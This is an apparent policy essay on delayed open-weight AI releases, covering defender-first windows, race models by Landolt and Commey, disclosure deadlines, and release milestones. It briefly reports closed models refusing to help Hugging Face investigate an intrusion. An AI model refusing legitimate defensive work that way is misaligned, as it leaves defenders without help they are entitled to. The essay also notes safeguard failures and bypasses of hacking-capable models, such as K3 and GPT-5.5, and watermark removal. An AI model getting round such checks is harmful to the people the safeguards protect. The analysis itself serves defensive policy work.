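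If a developer hosts a model before releasing its weights and opens the service to everyone, rivals can start distilling it on the first day. Restricting access to vetted defenders makes distillation much harder, so the time until an equivalent appears depends partly on which customers the developer chooses to serve.

### Should open models stay behind?

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to the aim of holding open models back. It argues that American companies had settled on publishing older capabilities and selling the newest, and that this would leave everyone else dependent on a few firms. It argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on strong evidence of a risk that can't be reduced more cheaply by other means, such as patching software or controlling the ingredients of weapons.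 It allows for mandatory outside testing before release.

The article's claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages was defensible on the evidence available in August 2025, but it is hard to maintain for hacking after Mythos Preview and K3.1 Pro. Its warning about dependence has held up better, since closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an intrusion.

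If developers delay the open release of every model, users of open models are always behind by the length of the delay, even though each model eventually becomes open. A two-week delay would add little to a four-month lag, but a six-month delay would more than double it.

Supporters of delay can answer that defenders need longer to adapt than attackers do. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital can't. Supporters can also say that the claim about rivals is too strong when applied to the developer of the best open model. GLM-5.3 was still the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index on October 16, about seven weeks after the planned release of its weights. If Z.ai had waited those seven weeks, attackers would have had only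 weaker open models. The benefit would have been partial, because K3 would have been good enough for some attacks, but another developer's release would not have cancelled it out.

### Getting rivals to wait

A delay would last longer if several developers observed it, though a few holdouts can undo most of the gain. As an invented example, suppose three rivals could each publish an equivalent model, with the same chance of doing so every month and an average wait of 12 months. If they act independently, the first release comes after 12 ÷ 3 = 4 months on average. Persuading one rival to wait raises this to 6 months and persuading a second raises it to 12, so each rival persuaded adds more time than the one before.

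Governments could in principle require all developers to delay open releases. K3's release in July 2026 set off a debate in the United States about banning Chinese open models. According to Mozilla, Washington "debated a ban and declined it". Axios reported in mid-August that the Trump administration still appeared to be considering rules for open models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of frontier models covered certain closed models but reportedly no open ones.

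A ban on using Chinese models would have done little to delay attackers, who could have ignored the law and downloaded the weights abroad. It would mainly have stopped American companies from using the models, including for defence. Threatening a ban might be more useful, since a Chinese lab that wants to keep its American customers could agree to delay releasing its weights. Nobody has tried this.

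China's government has more direct control over the labs that lead in open models. Its commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI technologies in October 2026, but the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports. The draft seems designed to keep such releases going, although the government could in principle use licensing to require a delay.

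The developers have no known agreement to delay releasing weights. Z.ai and Moonshot each chose to wait about two weeks in the second half of 2026, but neither made its delay conditional on the other's. An agreement between them would be more useful than most, because the two companies alternated in having the best open model from June to November. DeepSeek would still have to join, because its V4.1-Flash beat Moonshot's K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws.

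## How long should the delay be? Two mathematical models

A delay stops protecting people once a rival publishes an equivalent model, but that limit doesn't show how much defenders can get done before then. Two papers from July 2026 model the delay as a race between people who repair software flaws and people who exploit them. Landolt and colleagues work out the best length for the delay, assuming attackers can't get the new AI model any other way. Commey includes substitute models in the race and derives the probability that defenders finish first.

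### A race in weekly rounds

Landolt and colleagues set up a game with three players: an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first. It can withhold a new AI model from both other players, or give it to the defender straight away and decide how many rounds the attacker must wait for it. A wait of zero is a public release. While waiting, the attacker has only the previous generation of AI.

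The defender and the attacker then compete over one, two or three software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch and test it before shipping it. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. In each round, each player attempts one step on one flaw, and the chance of success depends on the player's AI model. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also take a shortcut, finding the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one.

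A round lasts seven days, and the game ends after 48 of them. In every round in which the attacker has a working exploit, the defender loses one unit of welfare, multiplied by the share of systems without the patch. That share falls slowly. Landolt and colleagues took an average repair time of 63 days, or nine rounds, and assumed that one-ninth of systems install the patch in each. An attacker whose exploit is ready when the patch ships can therefore still do as much damage as in five rounds against completely unpatched systems:

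(9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 9 = 5

Both players can see how far the other has got. This is unrealistic, but it lets Landolt and colleagues calculate the best play for each side by starting from the last round and working backwards. They repeat the calculation for every possible wait and pick the one with the highest payoff for the lab:

payoff = defender's welfare − delay cost × rounds of waiting

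### When both sides get a better model

The outcome depends on the chance of success at each step. The table shows the chances per round that Landolt and colleagues used for three AI models. The last two rows follow from the others, because a step with a chance p of success takes 1/p rounds on average.

| Step | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (either side) | 7% | 22% | 31% |
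| Write an exploit | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| Work out an exploit from a patch | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| Write a patch | 9% | 24% | 31% |
| Test the patch | 12% | 29% | 37% |
| Average rounds to an exploit, without the shortcut | 39.3 | 11.7 | 7.1 |
| Average rounds to a tested patch | 33.7 | 12.2 | 9.2 |

If both sides use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the defender usually has a tested patch before the attacker has an exploit, but if both use Mythos Preview, the attacker is about two rounds ahead. Both sides work faster with better AI, but the defender has one more step. The chance of writing an exploit also nearly doubled between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, while the chance of writing a patch rose by less than a third.

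In the full game, moving both players from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare hardly changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, in which both sides become more capable but the defender ends up no safer.

A defender-first window changes whether the defender or the attacker finishes first. A defender with Mythos Preview needs 9.2 rounds on average to produce a tested patch, while an attacker limited to Opus 4.6 needs 11.7 to produce an exploit. The defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker, since a good model helps very little when the attacker has it too.

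### The best window for Mythos Preview

With two flaws, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 rounds, or 168 days. This lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, the best window is 12 rounds, or 84 days, because the defender does not have to divide its time. For comparison, nine weeks passed between the announcement of Project Glasswing and the public launch of a model of the same class.

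Most of the gain from waiting comes well before the game ends. If the attacker stayed one generation behind throughout, the defender's welfare would rise by 3.75, from −13.22 to −9.47. The 24-round window achieves 3.48 of that. Waiting another 24 rounds could add at most 0.27, but if each round of delay lowered welfare by 0.05, the extra wait would mean a loss of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2.

The 168-day result depends heavily on the assumed waiting cost of 0.05, which no data support. Landolt and colleagues tried a range of costs and found that the best window gets shorter as the cost rises. The best window falls between zero and the maximum only when the cost is within a certain range, and they chose a value in that range. A company that loses more by waiting would choose a shorter window, even if a longer one would be better for the public.

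Another problem is that Landolt and colleagues included at most three flaws, so that a computer could solve the game, while Anthropic's models have found thousands. The best window doubled when the number of flaws rose from one to two, but it would be wrong to multiply the window by the number of flaws, because thousands of teams can also work on them at the same time.

The case for having a window is stronger than the case for any particular length. Using the version with one flaw, Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the chances of success 150 times for each of four successive upgrades from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. Some window beat immediate release in 80% to 95% of the trials, depending on the upgrade. The figure for Mythos Preview was 95%, and the best length was mostly between 9 and 15 rounds.

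### Estimates from a panel of language models

Nobody can observe the chance that an attacker with a given AI model writes an exploit in a given week. Landolt and colleagues therefore had five copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimate it from test results and the developers' own documents. They told each copy to answer as a different security expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

Lorenz and Fritz, who also worked on the game, described the procedure in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). They adapted the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In that method, experts give separate estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's arguments, and revise their figures. A human panel takes months and is expensive, while language models can repeat the exercise whenever new evidence appears.

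To test their version, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about five percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. This is good evidence that such panels can predict benchmark scores. But a weekly chance of writing an exploit is a different kind of quantity, and there is no true value to check the panel's estimate against.

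The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Depending on the benchmark, the true score fell within their stated ranges in only 39% to 80% of cases. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a human study of ransomware, discussion reduced the average difference between experts run on the same language model from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, but the difference between language models stayed above 4 points. Landolt and colleagues based their random trials on the spread among five copies of one model, so those trials probably understate the true uncertainty.

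Some of the estimates also look slow. At 29% per round, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs about 24 days on average to turn a published patch into an exploit, yet Landolt and colleagues cite evidence that this now takes hours. Changing this number had little effect in their sensitivity tests, where the speed of writing and testing patches mattered most for both attacks and welfare. But if a round doesn't match a real week, 24 rounds can't be reliably converted to 168 days. Landolt and colleagues also warn of this, and describe their result as a strategy rather than a precise duration.

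### Sixty-three days to repair

Landolt and colleagues took only one input, the repair time, from real-world measurements. It comes from the *2025 Vulnerability Statistics Report* (2025) by Edgescan, a security-testing company, which analyses flaws in the systems of hundreds of organisations. Edgescan measures the average time from detecting a flaw to confirming its repair. The 63 days used in the model is the average for software companies, the fastest of 14 industries. Construction companies averaged 104 days.

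Landolt and colleagues treat this average as the time by which every system has the patch. But if installations are spread evenly over 63 days, the average system gets the patch after about 32 days. For the average to be 63 days, the rollout would have to last 126 days, or 18 rounds instead of nine. Some flaws also stay open much longer. In organisations with more than 1,000 employees, 45% of the flaws found over twelve months were still unrepaired.

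Edgescan's *Vulnerability Statistics Report 2026* gives somewhat better figures for software companies (53 days) and worse ones for construction (123 days). Large organisations left 37% of flaws open. A hospital or a builder is therefore likely to remain exposed for longer than anyone in the game. Slow installation also makes the attacker's shortcut more valuable.

### Three weeks without a rival

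The attacker in the game never gets the new AI model early and never finds another one like it. Neither assumption held for Mythos Preview. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the outsiders who got access on the day of the announcement guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

A rival model also appeared quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found the two models about equally capable. Willison (2026) noted on April 30, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that GPT-5.5 was already on general release. OpenAI's safeguards may have kept many attackers from using GPT-5.5's full abilities. But an attacker who got around them was no longer a generation behind, with 21 of the 24 rounds left.

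Landolt and colleagues leave competition between labs to future work. Commey's formula includes it from the start.

### The chance that defences come first

Commey reduces the race to two waiting times. Selected defenders need some time to get protection into use, and attackers need some time to obtain a substitute for the withheld model. Three numbers describe the race:

- μ, the deployment rate: defenders need 1/μ years on average;
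- λ, the substitution rate: attackers need 1/λ years on average;
- τ, the length of the window in years.

The defenders succeed if they finish before the attackers have a substitute and before the window closes. Commey assumes that the two waiting times are independent and exponential, so each side's chance of finishing tomorrow is the same however long it has already waited.

The chance that the defenders finish in a very short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that the attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up the results over the whole window gives

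∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first part, μ/(μ+λ), is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's baseline has μ = 2.5, so defenders take nearly five months on average. Suppose that λ = 3, so attackers take four. For a window of six months, the formula gives

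2.5/5.5 × (1 − e^(−5.5 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.455 × 0.936 ≈ 0.43

The table compares this with Commey's own baseline of λ = 0.95, at which attackers take more than twelve months on average.

| Window | Defences come first, λ = 3 | Defences come first, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 7% | 7% |
| 3 months | 34% | 42% |
| 6 months | 43% | 60% |
| 1 year | 45% | 70% |
| No limit | 45% | 72% |

These rates are illustrative. Commey assumed his, and nobody has measured how long real attackers take. A value of 3 corresponds to four months, the short end of AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. But the gap between two releases is not the time an attacker needs, which may be shorter for a state and longer for an amateur.

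### Why extra time soon stops helping

With λ = 3, doubling the window from six months to a year raises the chance of success by only about two percentage points. In 94% of cases, at least one side has finished by six months, so more time can't change who came first. The defenders win fewer than half of the remaining 6%.

Speeding up defenders helps much more than lengthening the window. If they needed two and a half months on average (μ = 5) instead of five (μ = 2.5), the chance of success within six months would rise from 43% to 61%. At the slower pace, the chance never exceeds 45%, however long the window. Commey gives a more extreme example, in which defenders take two years on average and attackers three months. The chance of success is then about 11% whether the window lasts one year or forever. He also proves that if the head start is the only benefit of waiting, and waiting has some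 downside, the best window shrinks towards zero as attackers get faster.

Anthropic's figures for open-source software give a rough guess at μ for volunteer maintainers. At most 39% of the flaws reported by May 22 had a known patch 164 days later, which corresponds to a μ of about 1.1 a year. With λ = 3, a six-month window would succeed 23% of the time and a one-year window 26%. These percentages would be higher if Anthropic's count missed some patches, and lower if users were slow to install them.

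Leaks reduce the chances further. Commey leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, but they can be included in λ because a leak is another route to the model. If the weights have a 5% chance of leaking each month, λ rises by about 0.6 and the chance of success within six months falls from 43% to 39%.

The 168-day window of Landolt and colleagues depends on attackers having no substitute. By the same arithmetic, if attackers take four months on average to find one, the chance that they still have none after 168 days is e^(−3 × 168/365), or about 25%, so the condition would usually fail before the window ended. For the 84-day window, the chance is about 50%.

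The exponential assumption affects the short windows most. It makes success as likely on the first day as on any later one. Finding, patching and installing take at least some weeks, so 7% is probably too high for eleven days. The assumption also allows substitutes to appear on the first day. If a rival's model always arrived after exactly four months, defenders with μ = 2.5 would finish before it 57% of the time, and waiting beyond four months would add nothing. The formula also treats "defences come first" as a single event, whereas real defenders finish some repairs early and never finish others.

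### Four policies compared

A head start is only one consideration in choosing a release policy. Commey therefore also compares the total welfare from four policies:

- hosting the model permanently without publishing its weights;
- giving selected defenders a window, then publishing the weights with safeguards;
- publishing the weights with safeguards immediately;
- publishing them immediately with minimal restrictions.

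One model takes the benefits of use and subtracts the harm from sophisticated and opportunistic attackers, the losses from delay, and a one-time loss because open release is irreversible. Defenders reduce the harm, and more of them can do so when the weights are public. Safeguards that experts can remove still have some value because they deter some casual misuse.

Commey varied thirteen of the inputs and calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations. He then repeated this with wider ranges for every input.

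| Policy | Best in, original ranges | Best in, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Permanent hosting | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate release, minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares count combinations of invented inputs and are not probabilities. Permanent hosting came third with narrower ranges, winning only 7.7% of the time, and rose to a near tie for first only because Commey widened them. In 118 of its 642 wins, the defender-first window was ahead by less than 0.01 units of welfare, compared with a typical margin of 0.227 across all policies.

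The comparison is more useful for showing what the choice depends on. Permanent hosting came out best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 26.8% of combinations when wide access did little to improve defence and 60.4% when it did a lot. How much value was placed on the benefits of open models mattered at least as much as how fast attackers found substitutes, so two people who agree on every security question could still disagree about the policy.

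With Commey's baseline inputs, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. He warns against reading this as a recommendation, because he capped the window at two years and the result is close to the cap. Its advantage over immediate release with safeguards is also small, with a welfare of −1.067 compared with −1.112.

The head start explains little of the 1.72-year delay. At the baseline rates, lengthening the window from one year to 1.72 raises the chance that defences come first only from 70% to 72%. Most of the reason for waiting so long must come from other parts of the calculation. During the window, opportunistic misuse runs at 4% of the level it would have after an open release without safeguards. Commey also discounts future losses at 35% a year, so a loss 1.72 years away counts for about 55% of the same loss today. Postponing harm is a legitimate reason to delay, but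 its weight here comes from a discount rate that Commey assumed and did not vary.

He did vary how long each side needs to start using downloaded weights. Immediate release with safeguards then did better than a period of closed deployment only when defenders could start using the weights sooner than sophisticated attackers. That condition would be hard to meet for a model as large as Kimi K3, which few hospitals could run.

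### If attackers can use the hosted model

Both papers assume that attackers can't use the new model during the window. A developer can try to ensure this by admitting only vetted defenders. Moonshot instead sold access to K3 to everyone while keeping the weights private. An attacker with an account doesn't need a substitute, so the 7% chance for an eleven-day window doesn't apply to K3's eleven days.

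In Landolt and colleagues' game, a public service that answers every request is equivalent to a window of zero, even if the weights stay private for a year, because the attacker and the defender have the same AI model from the first round. K3 came close to this, since its safeguards failed to prevent offensive use in British and American government tests.

Safeguards and bans can restore part of the head start. Suppose, as an invented example, that they keep half of all attackers from getting useful help and the other half get everything they want. With μ = 2.5 and λ = 3, a six-month closed period would put defences in place first against about 21% of attackers, half of the 43% in the table. But safeguards may also refuse defenders' requests, which would lower μ and reduce this share further. Landolt and colleagues say they would like to add security guardrails to their game.

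The formula also counts only the selected defenders, while public access lets many more people look for flaws in their own systems. A developer could combine exclusive and public access by admitting vetted defenders first, then selling hosted access to everyone, and publishing the weights last. Only the first stage would count as the window in either paper, so if defenders had exclusive access for two months of a six-month closed period, τ would be one-sixth of a year. With μ = 2.5 and λ = 3, defences would have about a 27% chance of coming first.

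## Should the delay end on a date or when defences are ready?

A developer that hosts a model before releasing its weights must decide what will end the closed period. It can set a calendar delay, which fixes the length in advance, as Moonshot did when it launched Kimi K3 with a promise to publish the weights eleven days later. Or it can set a defence milestone, which is a defensive result that outsiders can check, and publish the weights only after defenders reach it. For example, it could wait until vendors have patched a certain share of the flaws reported to them. OpenAI, xAI, Moonshot and Z.ai all published weights without setting a defence milestone.

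### What the written proposals ask for

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues measures that writers of safety standards can copy into their own documents. One entry is the staged release of weights, in which the developer first offers the model through an API, to trusted partners or to the public, and looks for harmful capabilities. The developer may then train the model further for safety, and publishes the weights if it is confident that the model poses "minimal systemic risk".

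The entry doesn't specify how long the closed period should last or how to test that confidence. This is partly deliberate, because the catalogue describes measures without prescribing when to use them. But the condition also concerns only the model, so a developer could meet it while hospitals were still running unpatched software.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recommend staged deployment so that developers can notice unexpected uses and change their safeguards or release plans. They expect that developers who offer hosted fine-tuning as one of the stages will usually not want to filter out harmful training data, because they want to see how people will misuse the model once its weights are public. Not filtering would make the stage more informative, but unless developers vet their users, it would also give attackers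 much of what the delay is meant to keep from them.

Another option is a halfway stage in which part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest stays on the developer's servers. This is not yet a practical alternative to hosting the whole model, because attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, and constant communication between the two parts slows the model down.

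Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of 16 open model families, including gpt-oss, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and found no mention of staged deployment. A developer may still have staged its release without documenting it. Stability AI, for example, hosted Stable Diffusion, one of the 16, before publishing the weights. But a developer that never describes its closed period as a safety measure gives outsiders no criteria for judging that period.

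Tse and colleagues' framework, which the consultancy Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for staged or restricted release, and a red zone in which the developer suspends release. The zone depends partly on "societal resilience", meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish now and acceptable later, after defences have improved. This is the reasoning behind milestones, but the framework contains no measure of resilience and no figure that a society would have to reach.

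Their example of good practice is GLM-5.3. Z.ai published the model's weights once it had finished its own safety evaluations and release preparations, which took about two weeks. It did not wait for anyone to install a patch.

Commey comes closest to a list of real milestones. He would tie release to tested patches, protected systems, coverage of the open-source components that other software relies on, and support for organisations that could not otherwise put defences in place. He would also have the developer state in advance what would reopen the decision:

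- the release of comparable weights abroad;
- a large fall in the cost of running models;
- evidence that people have removed the safeguards;
- a failure to deliver promised protections.

He doesn't say how many patches or protected systems would be enough.

The term "staged release" adds to the vagueness. *Staged release*, a forum post, complains that the term once meant publishing weaker versions first, as with GPT-2, and now covers almost any narrow first release. According to the post, staged release probably matters little for a hosted model that the developer already tests and monitors well. A commenter replied that the term also implies not publishing weights immediately, and that it is important to demand this for any model claimed to match or exceed the current frontier.

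### Laws and official codes

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because the developers can hardly monitor misuse afterwards. For open models that pose systemic risk, Tse and colleagues add adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. One of the code's examples of a safety measure is staging access by not offering the weights for download at first. Developers may choose that measure or others, and the code does not specify how long to withhold the weights.

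China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, some of which must pass a security assessment. According to Commey, the rules govern the hosted service within China and do not let the authorities recall copies of the weights held abroad. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that the United States had only voluntary guidelines and Britain had no framework specific to open-weight models. None of these rules, as described, requires a period of closed deployment before release.

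### What deadlines did for software

Software security has used fixed dates for much longer. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) modelled a public body that decides how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor that decides when to patch it. The vendor bears only part of the damage that attacks do to its customers, so it tends to patch later than would be best for society. A shorter period of secrecy pushes it to patch sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared records of real flaws and also found that disclosure speeds up patches.

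The best-known disclosure deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. When its researchers let vendors set the timing, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team now gives vendors 90 days to release a patch and publishes the technical details if they miss that deadline. If a vendor releases a patch in time, the team waits 30 days after the patch before publishing, so that users can install it.

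Google Project Zero (2019) keeps a running count of the results. From February 2015, when it introduced a 14-day grace period, to July 2025, it recorded 1,927 flaws:

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patched within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Patched in the grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a patch | 60 | 3.1% |

The team has made only 10 exceptions to the rule in 2,103 cases. It also reports that one vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years. There is no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the speedup the deadline caused, but together with the two studies, these figures are good evidence that deadlines make vendors respond faster.

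However, these deadlines work on a particular kind of vendor. According to Schoen (2022), 64% of the 376 flaws Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021 went to Microsoft, Apple and Google, which have large security teams and reputations to protect.

Defenders can also plan for a date, and anyone can see whether the developer has kept to it, as users of Grok 3 did when xAI's promised date passed. Publicity can also add pressure before the deadline. Willis (2025) announced that Google Project Zero would name the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The team's *Reporting Transparency* page shows that Project Zero still gave vendors 90 days in November 2026, even though AI had by then made flaws much easier to find.

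### Where the comparison fails

When Project Zero reports a flaw in an iPhone, Apple has to fix it, and customers will blame Apple if it doesn't. Nobody has the same responsibility for the misuse of a model. A publication date for weights puts only a little pressure on each of thousands of software makers, hospitals and utilities, and each can hope that attackers will choose somebody else. EFF raised this objection in 2019, when OpenAI compared its handling of GPT-2 to responsible disclosure.

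Missing the deadline also has different consequences. Project Zero argues that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers very little, because an attack usually needs several flaws and a patch tends to follow soon. Publishing a model's weights gives attackers a complete tool that they can keep. A developer that promises to publish on a fixed date, whether or not defences are ready, is threatening people who may have had no way to prepare.

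Deadlines also do little to speed up people who are already overloaded, such as volunteer maintainers with full-time jobs. Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws in its whole history by July 2025. Anthropic's models had produced 5,087 reports to open-source maintainers by November 2026, and maintainers had patched 12% of them.

The closest precedent in Project Zero's records is probably Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that many companies had to address together. The team waited 216 days before publishing them, more than twice its normal limit. It usually refuses to share reports early with other affected organisations because it has found that such sharing leads to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. A defender-first window depends on such sharing, so it runs the same risks.

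### The case for milestones, and its weaknesses

Commey's formula shows that a closed period can run its full length without protecting anyone if defenders are slow and attackers are fast. A milestone keeps the developer from counting such a period as a success. It can also reflect differences that a test of the model would miss. Commey points out that two equally capable models may need different release policies if attackers can find a substitute for one more easily, or if defenders can act faster against one.

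Milestones also give a developer that wants to publish a reason to help defenders. Paying maintainers to write patches brings the release closer under a milestone, but not under a calendar delay.

Someone has to certify the result, though, and even simple counts are hard to check. Anthropic's two records of patched flaws, for example, did not match. Thinking Machines plans to ask whether the ecosystem is ready but has not yet decided how to measure readiness. Özcan and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes develop risk thresholds and testing methods. Those institutes have experience testing models, which is different from measuring how many hospitals have installed an update.

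The developer can't be the one to decide when defences are ready, because it has an interest in the answer. A company that earns its money from hosted access could set a milestone that defenders will never reach, while one that wants to win users quickly could choose a milestone that they have almost reached already.

Milestones also reverse the incentive that makes deadlines work. A slow vendor risks embarrassment and attack under a deadline, but a milestone gives it more time because the weights stay closed until it finishes. Some of the largest software vendors also sell access to AI models, and might not mind if an open competitor had to wait.

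Some defenders will never finish securing their systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that critical infrastructure can run unpatched software for years or even decades. The equipment may have to run without interruption, the software's maker may have gone out of business, or other machines may depend on the old version. Requiring every such system to be safe before release would in effect keep the weights closed permanently.

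Finally, a rival's release can make the milestone irrelevant. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that if developers disagree about precautions, a single unrestricted release of an equally capable model is enough to give malicious users an alternative. The developer's restraint then no longer protects the defenders, even though they are no safer than before.

### How long defences take

A reasonable milestone for one kind of threat may be out of reach for another.

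| Defence | Evidence on how long it takes |
|---|---|
| Patches from mostly large vendors | 90 days or less for 84.5% of Project Zero's reports since 2015 |
| Patches from open-source maintainers | At most 39% of Anthropic's early reports patched after 164 days |
| Repairs within organisations | 53 days on average in software companies and 123 in construction, according to Edgescan |
| Patches in critical infrastructure | Sometimes years or decades, according to Hendrycks and colleagues |
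| Detection of synthetic text | 95% accuracy after nine months of work on GPT-2, with no reported use by platforms |
| Vaccines and treatments for engineered pathogens | No general figure; slower than creating the threat, according to Hendrycks and colleagues |

A delay of a few months can achieve a lot for software if a capable company controls both the code and the updates, but much less if volunteers write the patches or operators can't stop their machines to install them.

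Synthetic media can become harder to detect once the closed period ends. Tse and colleagues explain that a hosting company can put a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies the source, into everything its model produces, but people who run the weights themselves can leave it out. Some researchers build the watermark into the weights instead, but Casper and colleagues report that it can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression. A detector that works well during the closed period may therefore fail soon after the weights are released.

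A useful milestone would require a detector that has been tested on unmarked output from modified versions of the model and that platforms are running. OpenAI estimated in 2019 that accuracy would have to be at least 99.9%. The GPT-2 episode gives no indication of how long that would take, and each new generator could set the work back.

Biological defences take the longest to develop. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that scientists would have to develop treatments for an engineered pathogen while it was already spreading, and that many viruses still have no cure. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could be quicker because it needs rules and cooperation from suppliers more than new science, so it would be a more realistic milestone than a vaccine. But screening blocks only one route to a weapon, and putting it in place would not make a dangerous model safe to publish.

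### When no delay is long enough

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose any public release of models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction. They would let a dangerous technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it gives attackers a catastrophic advantage. They compare releasing such a model's weights to publishing a recipe for a biological weapon, which anyone could use from then on. They suggest that publishing the weights may be much worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than states to make such weapons.

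This argument is strong for biology, where the harm could be enormous and defences take a long time. It is weaker for hacking in general. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as Chrome, can be fairly resilient, and see the greatest danger in infrastructure that goes unpatched.

Toner replies that restriction can't last. That is a good reason to prepare defences, but it doesn't oblige the first developer to release the weights. If only one company has a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, keeping the weights closed allows years of preparation, in Toner's view, and prevents an irreversible mistake, in the view of Hendrycks and colleagues. They disagree mainly about what happens later, when others can build a similar model. Any rule for ending a delay should therefore allow for the weights to stay closed.

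### A combined rule

Dates and milestones can be used together so that each covers some of the other's weaknesses. Suppose a developer has a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than any open model. On the day it gives selected defenders access, it announces four terms (the figures are invented):

1. **Minimum period.** It will not publish the weights before day 90, unless an early review (the fourth term) recommends publication sooner.
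2. **Milestones.** Vendors and maintainers must have patched 80% of the serious flaws that defenders report in the first 30 days, and users must have installed those patches on 70% of the machines that can be counted.
3. **Latest review date.** If defenders have not reached the milestones by day 270, a public review takes place.
4. **Early review.** A review takes place within 14 days if anyone publishes weights that match the model's hacking ability, or if the model's own weights leak.

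A government testing institute, not the developer, checks the milestones and conducts the reviews. It can recommend publishing the weights, waiting at most six more months, or continuing to host the model without publishing them. Each time, it gives its reasons and names the vendors that have not yet issued patches, much as Project Zero now names vendors at the start of its disclosure process.

The minimum period leaves time to discover problems that the milestones don't cover. It also limits the damage if the developer chose milestones that were too easy. The latest review date prevents the delay from continuing unnoticed, but unlike Project Zero's deadline, it doesn't trigger automatic publication.

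Which condition ends the delay depends on who has to fix the flaws. If they are mostly large vendors working at the pace in Project Zero's records, they will patch more than 80% of the flaws within 90 days of the last report, so by day 120. After another two months for installation, the developer could release the weights at around day 180.

Open-source maintainers would take much longer. After 164 days, at least 61% of Anthropic's early reports still had no known patch. If maintainers go on patching the same fraction of what remains in every further 164 days, the unpatched share after n such periods is 0.61 multiplied by itself n times. It falls to 20% after about 3.3 periods:

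0.61^3.26 ≈ 0.20, and 3.26 × 164 ≈ 535 days

Reaching the milestone would thus take about a year and a half, while open models have recently matched the best closed ones at hacking within four to seven months. In that time, maintainers would have patched only about 30% to 47% of the flaws, and the early review would probably come before the milestone. Even if the developer paid for enough help to double the pace of patching, reaching the milestone would take about nine months.

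At the early review, the institute would have to test whether the rival's model matches the withheld one at the dangerous task. A similar overall score isn't enough, as Kimi K3's poor results at exploiting flaws showed. If the models match, keeping the weights closed mostly deprives defenders of a tool, so the developer should publish them and continue to pay for patches. Otherwise, the delay can continue.

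For a biological threat, the latest review date would matter most. By day 270 there would still be no vaccine and perhaps no equivalent model, and the institute could recommend continued hosting for as long as that remained true.

An obvious weakness of the rule is that the least careful rival can trigger the early review. The rule also depends on an institute with enough staff and access to measure installed patches, and on a developer that keeps its word when the result is inconvenient. But it would delay release only briefly in the many cases where a delay serves no purpose. A developer whose model trails the best open ones would go straight to the early review, and could publish as soon as the tests confirmed that an equivalent was already available.
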